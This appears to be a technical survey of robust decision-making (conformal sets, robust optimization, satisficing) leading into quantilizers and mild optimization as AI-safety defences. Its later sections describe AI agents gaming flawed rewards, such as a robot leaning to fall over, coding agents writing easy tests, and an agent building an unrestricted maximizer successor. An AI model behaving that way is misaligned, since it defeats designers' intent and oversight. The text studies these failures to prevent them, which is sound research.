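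One test of the new algorithm used chest X-rays, with four possible conditions, four actions and a table of utilities drawn up with AI assistance. Choosing the action with the highest expected utility gave the best average result, but led to no action in more than 60% of COVID-19 cases. The new algorithm, with $\alpha=0.02$, brought this below 10% and reduced average utility by less than 5%. In a movie recommendation task with $\alpha=0.05$, it cut recommendations of films that the user would rate 1 or 2 by 75% and reduced average utility by 15%. Whether either trade is worthwhile depends on the utilities, which may understate the harm of some mistakes.

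An agent who cares about the average should not use the pure max-min rule, because it ignores everything outside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, derive the rule for this case. Let $v_{\text{in}}(d)$ be the lowest value of a decision inside the set and $v_{\text{out}}(d)$ its lowest value outside. The least favorable distribution puts probability $1-\alpha$ on the worst outcome inside and $\alpha$ on the worst outcome anywhere, so the lowest possible average is

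$$v_{\text{in}}(d)-\alpha\,\max\{v_{\text{in}}(d)-v_{\text{out}}(d),\,0\}.$$

Suppose project B could fail completely, with a value of −100, while A and C can't fall below zero. With the 90% set from the 19 rounds, B's lowest possible average is $0.9\times6.4-0.1\times100=-4.2$. The figures for A and C are 3.2 and 4.7, so the firm should fund C. This rule is very pessimistic because it assumes that every outcome outside the set is a total failure. In Wang and Dobriban's experiments on diagnosis and other safety-critical tasks, a method based on this rule reduced critical mistakes, mostly where outcomes outside the set were very harmful.

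### A guarantee for each action

A certificate that holds 90% of the time overall can fail much more often for a particular choice. Suppose again that A and B are both worth 8, that their errors are independent and normal, and that C is excluded. A joint 90% set for the two projects has $k=1.63$. The firm funds A about 12% of the time, and when it does, the certificate fails 43% of the time. When it funds B, the certificate fails 6% of the time. The firm picks A mainly when A's estimate is far too high, but it picks B so much more often that the overall failure rate is still about 10%.

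In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) require the certificate to hold with probability $1-\alpha$ for each action, among the cases in which the agent takes it. This is harder than coverage for groups named in advance, because changing the sets changes which actions the agent takes, and so changes the groups. Their algorithm fits a separate threshold for every action simultaneously, and they prove that the guarantee holds for a finite sample of exchangeable cases. But the earlier equivalence now holds in only one direction. The sets always yield a policy that meets the requirement, but it may not be the best such policy.

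On the same X-ray task with $\alpha=0.05$, their method was the only one that reached the target for every action, and it also made fewer critical errors. Its certificates were slightly lower than those of Risk-Averse Calibration. It recommended quarantine in 2.7% of cases, while the other methods never did. Its sets contained 3.37 of the four possible conditions on average, compared with 3.25 for the earlier algorithm. The stronger guarantee therefore made the sets only slightly larger, but both methods ruled out less than one condition on average. The theory covers only a finite list of actions, so it does not yet apply to dividing a budget.

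### What coverage does not promise

Even a guarantee for each action holds only on average over many cases. If a fifth of the cases are hard, a 90% set could cover 95% of the easy cases and 70% of the hard ones. Bao and colleagues point out that without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee coverage for every individual case unless its sets are too large to be useful.

Their individualized method, CROiMS, approximates it by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new one, both when calibrating the set and when choosing the model. In simulations, the methods that controlled only average coverage fell short of the target in the worst regions, while CROiMS approached it as the sample grew to 500. With $m$ features and a sample of size $n$, however, its error shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/(m+2)}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data with two features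 and about 500 times as much with seven.

Distribution shift breaks the guarantee. Suppose the three projects' errors are independent and normal, and the firm has the correct 90% threshold of 1.82. If a recession then lowers the worth of every project by one of its standard errors, coverage falls to 50%. The firm cannot detect this from its 19 old scores. A change in how the firm forecasts would also make the old and new scores non-exchangeable, so a firm whose rounds span many years should check for one.

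Past decisions can cause a similar problem when the records show only the outcome of the chosen option. In the dosing example, the fitted line is off by less than about 1.4 for 90% of the historical doses. A conformal set calibrated on those doses would therefore give the top dose a certificate of about 98, although its realized value is zero. The coverage is correct for doses like the historical ones, but the optimizer always picks the top dose.

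A firm that knows only how its chosen projects turned out can still set a limit on the next one's shortfall, the amount by which its outcome falls below its estimate. Suppose the firm funded the project with the highest estimate in each of 19 past rounds. If it follows the same rule in the next round, the 20 shortfalls are exchangeable, and the 18th smallest of the 19 past shortfalls is a valid 90% upper limit on the new project's shortfall. This limit already allows for the optimizer's curse because the past shortfalls include it. The guarantee no longer holds if the firm uses the limit to switch to another project.

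## Choosing how strong the correction should be

Every robust method so far requires the user to set one number: a number of standard errors, a radius or a coverage level. In the three-project example, the firm funds B for any $k$ between 2/3 and 4, though its certificate drops from 7.3 to 4 over that range. When a decision can change gradually, as an order size can, the number affects the decision too.

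There are three common ways to set it:

1. Fix a confidence level in advance, usually 90%, 95% or 99%. Compute the radius at which the set contains the truth with that probability, and solve the robust problem once.
2. Tune for the best held-out average. List candidate radii, including zero, and use cross-validation or the bootstrap to estimate the average value of each one's decision. Keep the radius with the highest average and solve again with all the data.
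3. Fix an acceptable target, such as a profit the firm must not fall below. Then find the decision whose worst-case value stays above the target over the largest possible set.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) found in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* that, on the same data, setting the amount of robustness by a fixed confidence level can give far too much protection, while tuning it for average performance can give none.

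### Why a little robustness cuts variance more than the mean

Gotoh and colleagues use a divergence penalty in which the adversary pays a price of $1/\delta$ per unit of divergence, so $\delta=0$ means no protection. For relative entropy and a small $\delta$, the worst case is roughly the mean minus $\delta/2$ times the variance, as the Taylor expansion for divergences showed. Write $m(d)$ for the average value of decision $d$, $S(d)$ for the variance of its outcomes and $d^*$ for the decision with the highest average. Maximizing $m-\tfrac{\delta}{2}S$ moves the decision by about $\delta S'/(2m'')$, with the derivatives taken at $d^*$. The effects of that move are

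$$\text{change in variance}\approx-\frac{\delta\,(S')^2}{2|m''|},\qquad \text{change in mean}\approx-\frac{\delta^2(S')^2}{8|m''|}.$$

The mean is flat at its peak, so a short step away barely lowers it. The variance usually isn't flat there, so the same step reduces it at once. Doubling the step length $\delta$ doubles the reduction in variance but quadruples the loss in the mean.

For example, if the retailer who buys at 2 and sells at 5 lowers the order from 92 units to 85, the variance of daily profit falls by 15% and its average by 0.4%. Lowering the order from 92 to 78 reduces the variance by 30% and the average by 1.7%.

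This is the variance of individual outcomes, which averages out in realized value. It still matters to someone who cares only about the average, because when outcomes are widely spread, a small error in their estimated probabilities can change the average a lot. A decision with less variance is therefore also less sensitive to a wrong model. With limited data, a little robustness can raise the mean, but the effect is small and can also be negative.

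The argument holds only if the average has a smooth peak. If the firm can divide its money among the three projects, the uncorrected choice is to put everything in A, where the average isn't flat. Moving money to B lowers the estimated value by 0.02 per percentage point, even for small moves.

### Too little and too much protection on the same data

Gotoh and colleagues first tested a logistic regression that diagnoses breast cancer, using 569 cases and ten measurements. The value was the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model predicts a case. They used the bootstrap to estimate its mean and variance on new data. At $\delta=0.2$ the mean improved by 1.1% and the variance fell by 33%. At $\delta=0.4$ the mean was back to about its uncorrected level, and the variance was almost 40% lower. Choosing $\delta$ by the mean alone would therefore give 0.2 and miss the further reduction in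 variance.

In their second test, they chose a portfolio of ten industry groups of American stocks using only 50 months of returns, so that the model would be very uncertain. A $\delta$ of 3 reduced the variance of the investor's utility by 42% and expected utility by 0.07%. With the utility function they used, that small loss is equivalent to losing about 0.07 percentage points of return a month, or 0.8 a year.

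| How the user sets $\delta$ in the portfolio | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest bootstrap average | 0 |
| Judgment, weighing mean against variance | 2 to 5 |
| 90% confidence level | 55 |
| 95% confidence level | 58 |
| 99% confidence level | 63 |

Tuning on the mean picked zero because average utility was lower at every positive $\delta$. The 42% does not affect this choice. Noise can also easily lead to the wrong choice, since the mean barely changes near its peak. The retailer's average profit differs by only 0.45 a day between orders of 92 and 85, while the standard error of that difference is about 2.3 with 50 days of data. The optimizer's curse also affects the winning held-out average, so the user needs fresh data to estimate the value of the resulting decision.

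The confidence levels were too cautious because, as in the earlier example with 50 possible outcomes, a set that is likely to contain the true distribution is much larger than a single decision requires. By the usual large-sample approximation, moving from 90% to 99% confidence raises the amount subtracted from 7.9 to only 8.7 standard errors. Changing the level therefore hardly changes the decision, and a confidence level that gave a $\delta$ of 3 would probably be close to zero. When Gotoh and colleagues tested the portfolios on three later periods of 50 months each, those based on confidence levels had low variance but substantially lower expected utility.

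### Drawing the mean-variance frontier

Gotoh and colleagues recommend plotting the mean against the variance for a range of $\delta$ and choosing from the plot. The true frontier depends on the unknown distribution, but the bootstrap can approximate it:

1. Choose a grid of values for $\delta$, including zero.
2. Draw a bootstrap resample of the data.
3. For each $\delta$, find the robust decision for this resample, then compute the mean and variance of its value over the original data.
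4. Repeat many times. For each $\delta$, average the means to get the frontier's mean. To get its variance, average the variances and add the variance of the means across resamples.
5. Plot the pairs. Increase $\delta$ from zero and stop when further reductions in variance start to cost too much of the mean.

The choice depends only on the relative shape of the curve. In a simulated stocking problem, the bootstrap curve came closer to the true shape as the sample grew from 10 to 30 to 50 observations. For the logistic regression, a frontier fitted on half the cases also led to good choices of $\delta$ on the other half. Step 5 still relies on judgment.

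### Starting from a target

A decision maker who can't say what radius is reasonable may still know what result would be acceptable. In 1956 Herbert Simon described *satisficing*, choosing an option that meets a target, or aspiration level, instead of searching for the best one. In the robust version, the decision maker chooses the option that can tolerate the most error and still meet the target. For the three projects, that is the one whose estimate exceeds the target by the most standard errors.

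| Target | Standard errors A can lose | Standard errors B can lose | Standard errors C can lose | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 0.4 | Misses at its estimate | Misses at its estimate | A |
| 7 | 0.75 | 1 | Misses at its estimate | B |
| 5 | 1.25 | 3 | 2 | B |
| 3 | 1.75 | 5 | 6 | C |

The firm chooses A for targets above 7.33, B for targets between 4 and 7.33, and C for targets below 4. An ambitious target brings back the optimizer's curse, because only the project with the inflated estimate seems able to meet it. A target that is too easy leads to the same excess caution as a large radius.

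Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, use a different measure of security, called *fragility*. Let $T$ be the target, $\hat u$ the forecast and $s(u)$ the distance of the outcome $u$ from the forecast. In its simplest form, the fragility of decision $d$ is the smallest $\kappa\ge0$ for which

$$v(d,u)\;\ge\;T-\kappa\,s(u)\qquad\text{for every possible } u .$$

Fragility is infinite for a decision that misses the target even when the forecast is right, and zero for one that meets the target in every case. The method chooses the decision with the lowest fragility. Long and colleagues themselves use the Wasserstein distance between probability distributions.

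*Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) explains how the two measures differ. The first gives a guarantee that holds in full up to some size of error and then ends, while the guarantee from fragility weakens steadily as the error grows, so the two can lead to different choices. If shortfalls can be any size, the fragility of a project whose estimate meets the target is its standard error. At a target of 5, the firm would therefore choose C under the fragility rule, although B's value could fall more standard errors below its estimate before missing the target.

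Long and colleagues report better results on new data with a target than with a radius in a portfolio problem and a stocking problem. But under certain conditions, a target and a radius are two ways of choosing from the same family of decisions, which is why Kurtz and van Parys call satisficing methods "robust formulations in disguise". In their example of a service hub, accepting a cost 4% above the best possible at the forecast gave the same location as robust optimization with a radius of 0.1. Under those conditions, any advantage of targets must come from choosing a better decision from that family, perhaps because people find a target easier to judge than a radius.

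### Coverage levels and targets on one frontier

Wang, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *On the Equivalence and Performance of Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Satisficing*, proved such a match for ambiguity sets. In *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, Zhao, Jiang and Qi extend it to conformal sets, with the conformal score as the distance $s(u)$. The match requires three conditions:

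- The possible decisions form a convex set, and the value is concave in the decision. Dividing a budget qualifies, but choosing one of three projects does not.
- Replacing the limit on the score with a suitable price per unit of score leaves the worst case unchanged. This holds, for example, when the value is linear in the outcome, the score is convex and the possible outcomes form a closed convex set.
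- The uncertainty affects only the objective, or only one constraint.

Let $\kappa^*(T)$ be the lowest fragility that any decision achieves at target $T$. The best certificate at radius $\theta$ is then

$$L(\theta)=\max_T\,\{\,T-\theta\,\kappa^*(T)\,\}.$$

Solving the robust problem therefore implicitly chooses a target. Conversely, a user who starts from a target gets the same decision by setting the radius to 1 divided by the slope of $\kappa^*$ at that target. For an ellipsoid of radius 2, the firm's earlier division was 12% in A and 88% in B. This division has a modeled value of 8.24 and a fragility of 1.00, so its certificate is $8.24-2\times1.00=6.24$. A firm that started from a target of 8.24 would choose the same division.

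The formula also gives the price of more protection. Raising the radius by a small amount lowers the certificate by $\kappa^*$ times that amount. If $c$ is the coverage and $f(\theta)$ is the density of conformal scores at the radius, then

$$-\frac{dL}{dc}=\frac{\kappa^*}{f(\theta)} .$$

Increasing reliability sacrifices a lot of performance when the decision is fragile or when few scores lie near the current radius. In the table, the firm divides its money and the three errors are independent and normal.

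| Coverage | Radius | Certificate | Fragility | Score density | Cost of one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 2.0 | 6.24 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 2.8 | 5.58 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 3.4 | 5.24 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The last percentage points of coverage make the decision less fragile, but they require a much larger uncertainty set here because so few scores lie that far out. A user can estimate the density of the scores from held-out data, though only roughly in the tail. If low density is the problem, a better forecast or score may help more than a different decision.

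### The knapsack and online-grocery tests

Zhao and colleagues first tested the methods on a knapsack problem in which the decision maker can take fractions of items whose utilities a model predicts. In this problem, the center of the uncertainty set mattered far more than its size. Raising the coverage from 60% to 95% changed the average utility of the conformal methods by at most 0.5%. At 95%, their average utility was between 1,291 and 1,310, compared with 1,311 for plain optimization. An ellipsoid built without the predictions was so conservative that the optimization selected no items at any coverage level.

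The curve matching radii to targets had steps, because one selection of items often stays optimal over a range of targets. As the target approached the best achievable utility, measuring fragility from 40 past observations increasingly left no decision that met the target. Measuring it from the forecast caused this problem only at the strictest targets.

The second test was to plan seven days of orders for each of 500 combinations of store and product, using data from the Chinese online grocer Dingdong Maicai. The best conformal method cost 7.7% less than plain optimization at 90% coverage and 9.0% less at 50% coverage. But the researchers had multiplied the actual demand by random factors between 0.8 and 1.4, which average 1.1, so some of the saving probably came from holding extra stock when demand turned out higher than forecast.

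In the target version, each target was a fixed percentage above the cost of a plan made with perfect knowledge of demand, so no real planner could calculate it in advance.

| Target, relative to the perfect plan's cost | Plans found, forecast version | Plans found, historical version | Average actual cost, forecast version | Average actual cost, historical version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 67% | 15% | 1.46 | 2.32 |
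| 1.20 | 82% | 28% | 1.39 | 1.98 |
| 1.40 | 92% | 52% | 1.43 | 1.70 |

The cost columns cover only the cases in which every method tested found a plan, so the rows aren't directly comparable. The forecast version was clearly better, but its average cost still exceeded the target in every row. A plan counts as found if it would meet the target were the forecast exactly right, so an overoptimistic forecast can make an unrealistic target look achievable. The least accurate of the three forecasting methods tested did find plans most often.

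The grocery problem also exposed a technical weakness in using fragility to compare plans. If demand has no upper limit, every plan that meets the target at the forecast can have the same fragility, set by the cost of a shortage. To tell plans apart, the researchers had to cap demand at its historical maximum, or at the forecast if that was higher. Kurtz and van Parys add that if losses can grow faster than in proportion to the error, there may be no decision with finite fragility.

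### Signs that a correction is too weak or too strong

| Sign | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Past certificates failed more often than the stated rate | Too weak, or conditions have changed | Recalibrate on recent cases |
| The chosen option is usually the one with the noisiest estimate | Too weak, or the distance ignores standard errors | Measure errors in standard errors before enlarging the set |
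| Resampling the data changes the decision drastically | Too weak | Move further along the mean-variance frontier |
| Only one option meets the target, and it has little data behind it | Target too ambitious | Lower the target until a well-measured option qualifies |
| The decision is the same whatever the data, such as equal shares or nothing at all | Too strong, or the set has a poor center | Improve the forecast, then reduce the radius |
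| Certificates that should hold 90% of the time have held in nearly all of many past cases | Too strong, or the set covers errors irrelevant to the decision | Try a set shaped for the decision, and recalibrate it on fresh data |
| A small cut in the radius raises the held-out mean noticeably and barely changes the variance | Too strong | Move back along the frontier |
| The certificate is lower than the guaranteed value of a safe option that the firm could have chosen | An error in the set or the solution, since the robust rule would have picked the safe option | Check that the model includes the safe option |

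## Optimizing less hard with quantilizers and other mild optimizers

A larger radius protects against bigger errors in the quantities a model includes, but not against omitting a quantity altogether. Suppose project A would pollute a river, and the firm's analysts estimated only profits. The standard error of 4 measures uncertainty about A's profit, so more pilot results would shrink it without revealing the cleanup cost. Held-out data and conformal scores would also miss that cost if the firm's records contain only profits.

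*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) works out when an imperfect objective is still safe to maximize. Suppose that modeled and realized value differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every available decision. If $c$ has the highest modeled value and $b$ is truly best, then

$$v_b-v_c\;\le\;(V_b+\varepsilon)-(V_c-\varepsilon)\;\le\;2\varepsilon .$$

Regret is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$. But an error that looks small on tested decisions can be much larger on the decisions an optimizer selects, like the top dose in the dosing example. And if the firm measures realized value by profit alone, its $\varepsilon$ also excludes effects on the river.

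*Mild optimization* means deliberately stopping short of the highest modeled value. Google DeepMind's research agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), motivates this with the intuition that finding a way to exploit a flawed objective probably takes more optimization than finding the behavior its designer intended.

### Satisficing

The simplest mild optimizer is a *satisficer*, which takes the first action whose modeled value exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 7, the firm funds A or B, whichever it examines first, whereas robust satisficing chose B.

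A threshold limits how much value the satisficer seeks but not the means it uses. A trading program that must earn a million dollars might do so by crashing the market. It might also build a second program that maximizes profit, since maximizing is an effective way to pass a threshold. If the threshold is out of reach, no action qualifies. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), agents that learn by trying options repeatedly keep exploring when the target is too high.

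### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more careful design in 2015. As MIRI's *New paper* explains, it requires a *base distribution* over actions, which might reflect how likely a person would be to take each one. A *$q$-quantilizer* then works as follows:

1. Rank the actions by modeled value.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their base probabilities add up to $q$. If the last action would exceed $q$, keep only part of its probability.
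3. Draw one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to the probability kept.

With $q=1$, the quantilizer simply imitates the base. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions that the base might take.

Write $p(a)$ for the base probability of action $a$ and $\pi(a)$ for the quantilizer's probability. The third step divides the kept probabilities by $q$, so $\pi(a)\le p(a)/q$ for every action. Now let $h(a)\ge0$ be the *hidden loss*, the amount by which the action's modeled value exceeds its realized value, and suppose that it averages $k$ under the base. Then

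$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,h(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a p(a)\,h(a)\;=\;\frac kq .$$

With $k=1$ and $q=0.1$, the average hidden loss is at most 10. It reaches 10 if all the hidden loss lies in the top tenth of actions. The user needs to know that the base distribution rarely causes much hidden loss, but not what the objective omits.

An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how $q$ matters. A text generator can give three answers to a question. It gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. A maximizer therefore always gives the third answer, which is the worst. A quantilizer would do this:

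| $q$ | Chance of the worst answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate values of $q$ beat both imitation and maximization. But when $q$ falls below about 0.06, the quantilizer does worse than the unoptimized generator, even though the average score keeps rising.

### A robust method with an unusual uncertainty set

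The quantilizer also solves a max-min problem. Let an adversary choose any hidden loss that averages at most $k$ under the base. A loss of $h(a)$ on one action uses up $p(a)h(a)$ of this budget, so the loss on that action can be as large as $k/p(a)$. The adversary does best by putting everything on the action with the highest ratio of $\pi(a)$ to $p(a)$. The certificate for any way $\pi$ of choosing actions is therefore

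$$L(\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a)\,V(a)\;-\;k\,\max_a\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)} .$$

If the decision maker limits the highest ratio to $1/q$, no action can have a probability above $p(a)/q$. The best plan gives actions this maximum probability in order of modeled value, starting with the highest, until the probabilities add up to one, as a quantilizer does. So for any $k$, some quantilizer has the highest certificate. An action outside the base has $p(a)=0$, so any chance of taking it makes the certificate worthless.

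When $k$ is known, we can find the best $q$ by adding actions from the highest modeled value down, as long as the next action's modeled value is above the current certificate. If modeled values under the base distribution are normally distributed, the best $q$ is about 18% when $k$ is a tenth of their standard deviation and about 2.6% when $k$ is a hundredth of it.

In the earlier uncertainty sets, the error allowed in an estimate is proportional to its standard error. In this one, it is inversely proportional to the action's probability under the base. That suits the dosing example, where neither shrinkage nor a conformal set exposed the worthless top dose. With the evenly spread historical doses as the base, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ draws a dose between 0.9 and 1. Its modeled average is 94.5 and its realized average is 90.9, compared with 50 for the historical doses. The average hidden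 loss under the base is 0.49, so the certificate is $94.5-0.49/0.1=89.6$, and the realized average exceeds it.

In this example 0.1 happens to be the best possible $q$. At 0.01, the realized average falls back to 50.

### The three projects

Suppose the firm's base distribution gives A, B and C equal probability. With $q=2/3$, the firm draws A or B, each with probability one half. The table shows the expected realized value under the earlier prior with a mean of 5. Under that prior, the average hidden loss across the three projects is 1.55, which is the value of $k$ in the certificates.

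| $q$ | Projects in the draw | Modeled average | Expected realized value | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | A | 10 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 2/3 | A, B | 9 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Quantilizing with $q=2/3$ reduces the average gap from 4 to 2.3 and beats both plain optimization and a random choice. But shrinkage and the robust rule with $k=1$ standard error both choose B, which is worth 7.4 on average. The quantilizer's choice is worth 0.7 less on average because it ignores the standard errors. It would choose each project with the same probability even if A were measured precisely and B noisily.

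This makes it a poor correction for ordinary noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several ways that optimizing a proxy fails, and suggests that they tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization. The first to appear is the optimizer's curse, which is selection for errors in the estimates, so slightly milder optimization is unlikely to remove it. A firm that worries about both noise and omissions could shrink its estimates before quantilizing. With the earlier posterior means, it would still draw A or B at $q=2/3$, but the modeled average would be 6.7 and the expected gap would be zero.

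### When the guarantee fails

The bound assumes that the objective leaves out only harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends it to cases where an action can be worth up to $g$ more than modeled. If the net hidden loss averages at most $k$ under the base, the quantilizer's realized average falls short of its modeled average by at most

$$\frac kq+\frac{1-q}{q}\,g .$$

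Suppose half of the base's actions are worth 99 more than modeled and the other half 101 less. Imitating the base loses only 1 on average, because the gains nearly cancel the losses. A quantilizer with $q=0.5$ might draw only from the bad half and lose 101. If hidden gains have no upper limit, only exact imitation ($q=1$) has a guarantee. If instead hidden losses have a limit and hidden gains do not, the best guarantee always comes from either full optimization or exact imitation.

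These methods also depend on a safe base distribution. Human behavior is a natural candidate, but in practice the base would usually be a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that an ideal Bayesian imitator can be an unsafe base for an agent that maximizes reward under a limit on relative entropy. After an unprecedented event, the imitator still assigns some probability to simple behavior that no person would choose, so the agent can adopt that behavior while keeping relative entropy low. The problem shrinks extremely slowly as training data grows.

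A quantilizer is stricter than a limit on relative entropy because it bounds the probability of every action separately. With $q=0.1$, its relative entropy from the base distribution is at most $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. If an action has a base probability of one in a million, the quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most one in 100,000. An agent that only has to keep its relative entropy below 2.3 could take that action about 20% of the time. But if a learned base distribution gives a dangerous action a probability of 5%, a 0.1-quantilizer may still take it half the time.

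The bound weakens quickly when the agent quantilizes each choice separately. If a keypad lock has a ten-digit code and the base presses digits at random, the base opens the lock once in ten billion attempts. Quantilizing each press with $q=0.1$ lets the agent pick whichever digit it ranks highest, so an agent that knows the code opens the lock every time. In general, $T$ separate draws can make a sequence up to $(1/q)^T$ times as likely. This is dangerous when harm arises only from a particular combination of choices. If each choice causes its own separate harm, the total hidden loss is still at most $1/q$ times the base's total. Quantilizing the whole sequence once restores the original bound, but the agent must then compare complete plans, and finding one in the top thousandth by sampling takes about a thousand draws.

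An agent that can build other agents raises a related problem. MIRI argues that a quantilizer avoids handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* replies, in effect, that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds a successor. Both points hold. Building a maximizer is at most $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution, but this bound gives little protection if the base consists of engineers who routinely build maximizers.

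The user must also choose $q$ without being able to measure $k$, because $k$ includes whatever the objective omits. Lowering $q$ looks like an improvement until the agent suddenly fails, as in the example of the three answers. *MONA* (2025), a study of another way to prevent AI systems from exploiting their rewards, also objects that both the quantile and the base distribution are hard to set.

### Carey's experiments

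Researchers soon adapted quantilizers to agents that learn from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyzes an agent that observes a false reward in some states. A maximizer might go straight to one of these corrupt states. The quantilizing agent instead picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there. If 1,000 states qualify and at most 10 of them are corrupt, the true reward is above the threshold with a probability of at least 99%.

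Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks in which the agent's reward differed from what the designer wanted:

| Task | What the agent's reward measured | What the designer wanted | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reaching the goal quickly | 901 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | A high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

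To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by the agent's reward, kept the top fraction $q$ and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey compared the quantilizer with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a standard reinforcement learning agent that maximized the reward.

In all three tasks, the maximizer obtained a high reward but did badly by the designer's standard. In Hopper, for example, it leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizer in every task. In Hopper, the quantilizer with $q=0.01$ was also substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger $q$ were not. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator.

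The paper's abstract therefore overstates the results when it reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines. In the experiments, staying close to human behavior avoided the worst failures, but optimizing within that range improved results further in only one of the three tasks. That task was not Video Pinball, the only one that meets the theory's condition that hidden rewards are never positive. One possible reason for the weak result in Video Pinball is a shortage of data, since the top 1% of 380 games is about four games. The guarantee also applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas a network trained on a sample of demonstrations only approximates one.

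### Tests and rival designs since 2019

Few direct tests exist. *Quantilization*, on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, most ways of limiting optimization were still untested in frontier AI systems by 2025. The exception was the method in *MONA*, which limits how far ahead the system is trained to optimize. For example, a coding agent that writes tests and then the code to pass them could learn to write easy tests. Under this method, an overseer rewards tests that look useful, and later success in passing them doesn't affect that reward. The method prevented this kind of exploit in experiments with language models.

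Viswanathan (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, tested another way to weaken the incentive to exploit small errors, which is to group similar rewards into clusters so that the agent gains nothing from tiny differences within a cluster. Agents trained on the clustered rewards exploited their rewards less and behaved better than agents trained on the original rewards. This result supports mild optimization in general but not the quantilizer's bound, because the method has no base distribution to limit how often the agent takes rare actions.

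*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) replaces maximization with a set of acceptable results, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. Its algorithm guarantees that the expected totals fall within this target set. Many policies usually qualify, which leaves the agent free to choose cautious actions. However, the guarantee relies on an accurate model of the environment and covers only the quantities in the target. Avoiding harm to anything else depends on additional safety criteria, which are heuristic.

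*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a pessimistic agent. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible that an action could bring a reward of $-L$, a large loss. Once it has consistently received high rewards, it avoids novel schemes that might lead to that loss. Whenever its predicted value drops below a threshold, a safe mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average regret relative to its best mentor shrinks toward zero. They also prove that its optimizing policy never causes an event of a sufficiently simple type before a mentor has caused one. Unlike a quantilizer's bound, this second guarantee does not weaken with every additional choice, but it requires mentors who are safe and available throughout.

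### What limiting optimization costs

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rejects satisficers and quantilizers because they restrict an agent's planning and execution as much on harmless tasks as on dangerous ones. It argues that the added safety is unlikely to justify the lost performance. The main bound supports this objection because it limits good actions as well as bad ones. If people succeed at a task once in 1,000 attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer based on their behavior succeeds at most once in 100. To make success likely, the user would need a $q$ near 0.001, which would raise the limit on hidden loss to 1,000 times the base's average.

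Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a reason to accept some of that cost. They first describe conditions under which a highly capable agent that maximizes a fixed objective causes a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. They then consider an agent that stays close to a baseline, the best behavior available to someone who knows nothing about the environment. The agent maximizes

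$$\lambda\times\text{expected proxy reward}\;-\;\text{relative entropy from the baseline}.$$

If some of the equally good baseline policies sometimes turn out better than others, then some proxy and some $\lambda>0$ exist for which the agent does better than the baseline on average, however little information the designer can supply. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law".

When $\lambda$ is small, the agent slightly raises the probability of policies with a high proxy reward, and true value increases at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true reward under the baseline. Even a weak positive correlation is therefore enough for some improvement. But the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists. A proxy with a negative correlation reduces true value from the start, and even a good one may improve it very little. Marklund and colleagues add that limiting an agent's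 capabilities also limits the value it can produce.

The two positions are compatible, because the theorem compares a limited agent with doing nothing new, while DeepMind's agenda is about what the agent could otherwise achieve. A quantilizer seems most useful when ordinary behavior is already acceptable, a modest improvement is worth having, and an undetected flaw in the objective could be very harmful. It helps little with problems that people almost never solve.

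A more fundamental objection is that a quantilizer is only a maximizer restricted to plans with short descriptions. Let $q=2^{-n}$. In a list of a few times $2^n$ plans drawn at random from the base, at least one will almost certainly be in the top fraction $q$, and writing down its position takes only slightly more than $n$ bits. A maximizer limited to descriptions of that length can therefore do about as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, if the base gives every $n$-bit plan a probability of at least roughly $2^{-n}$, a quantilizer with a slightly smaller $q$ matches the best of those plans. On this view, quantilizing adds nothing to the older idea of restricting how much an AI system can output.

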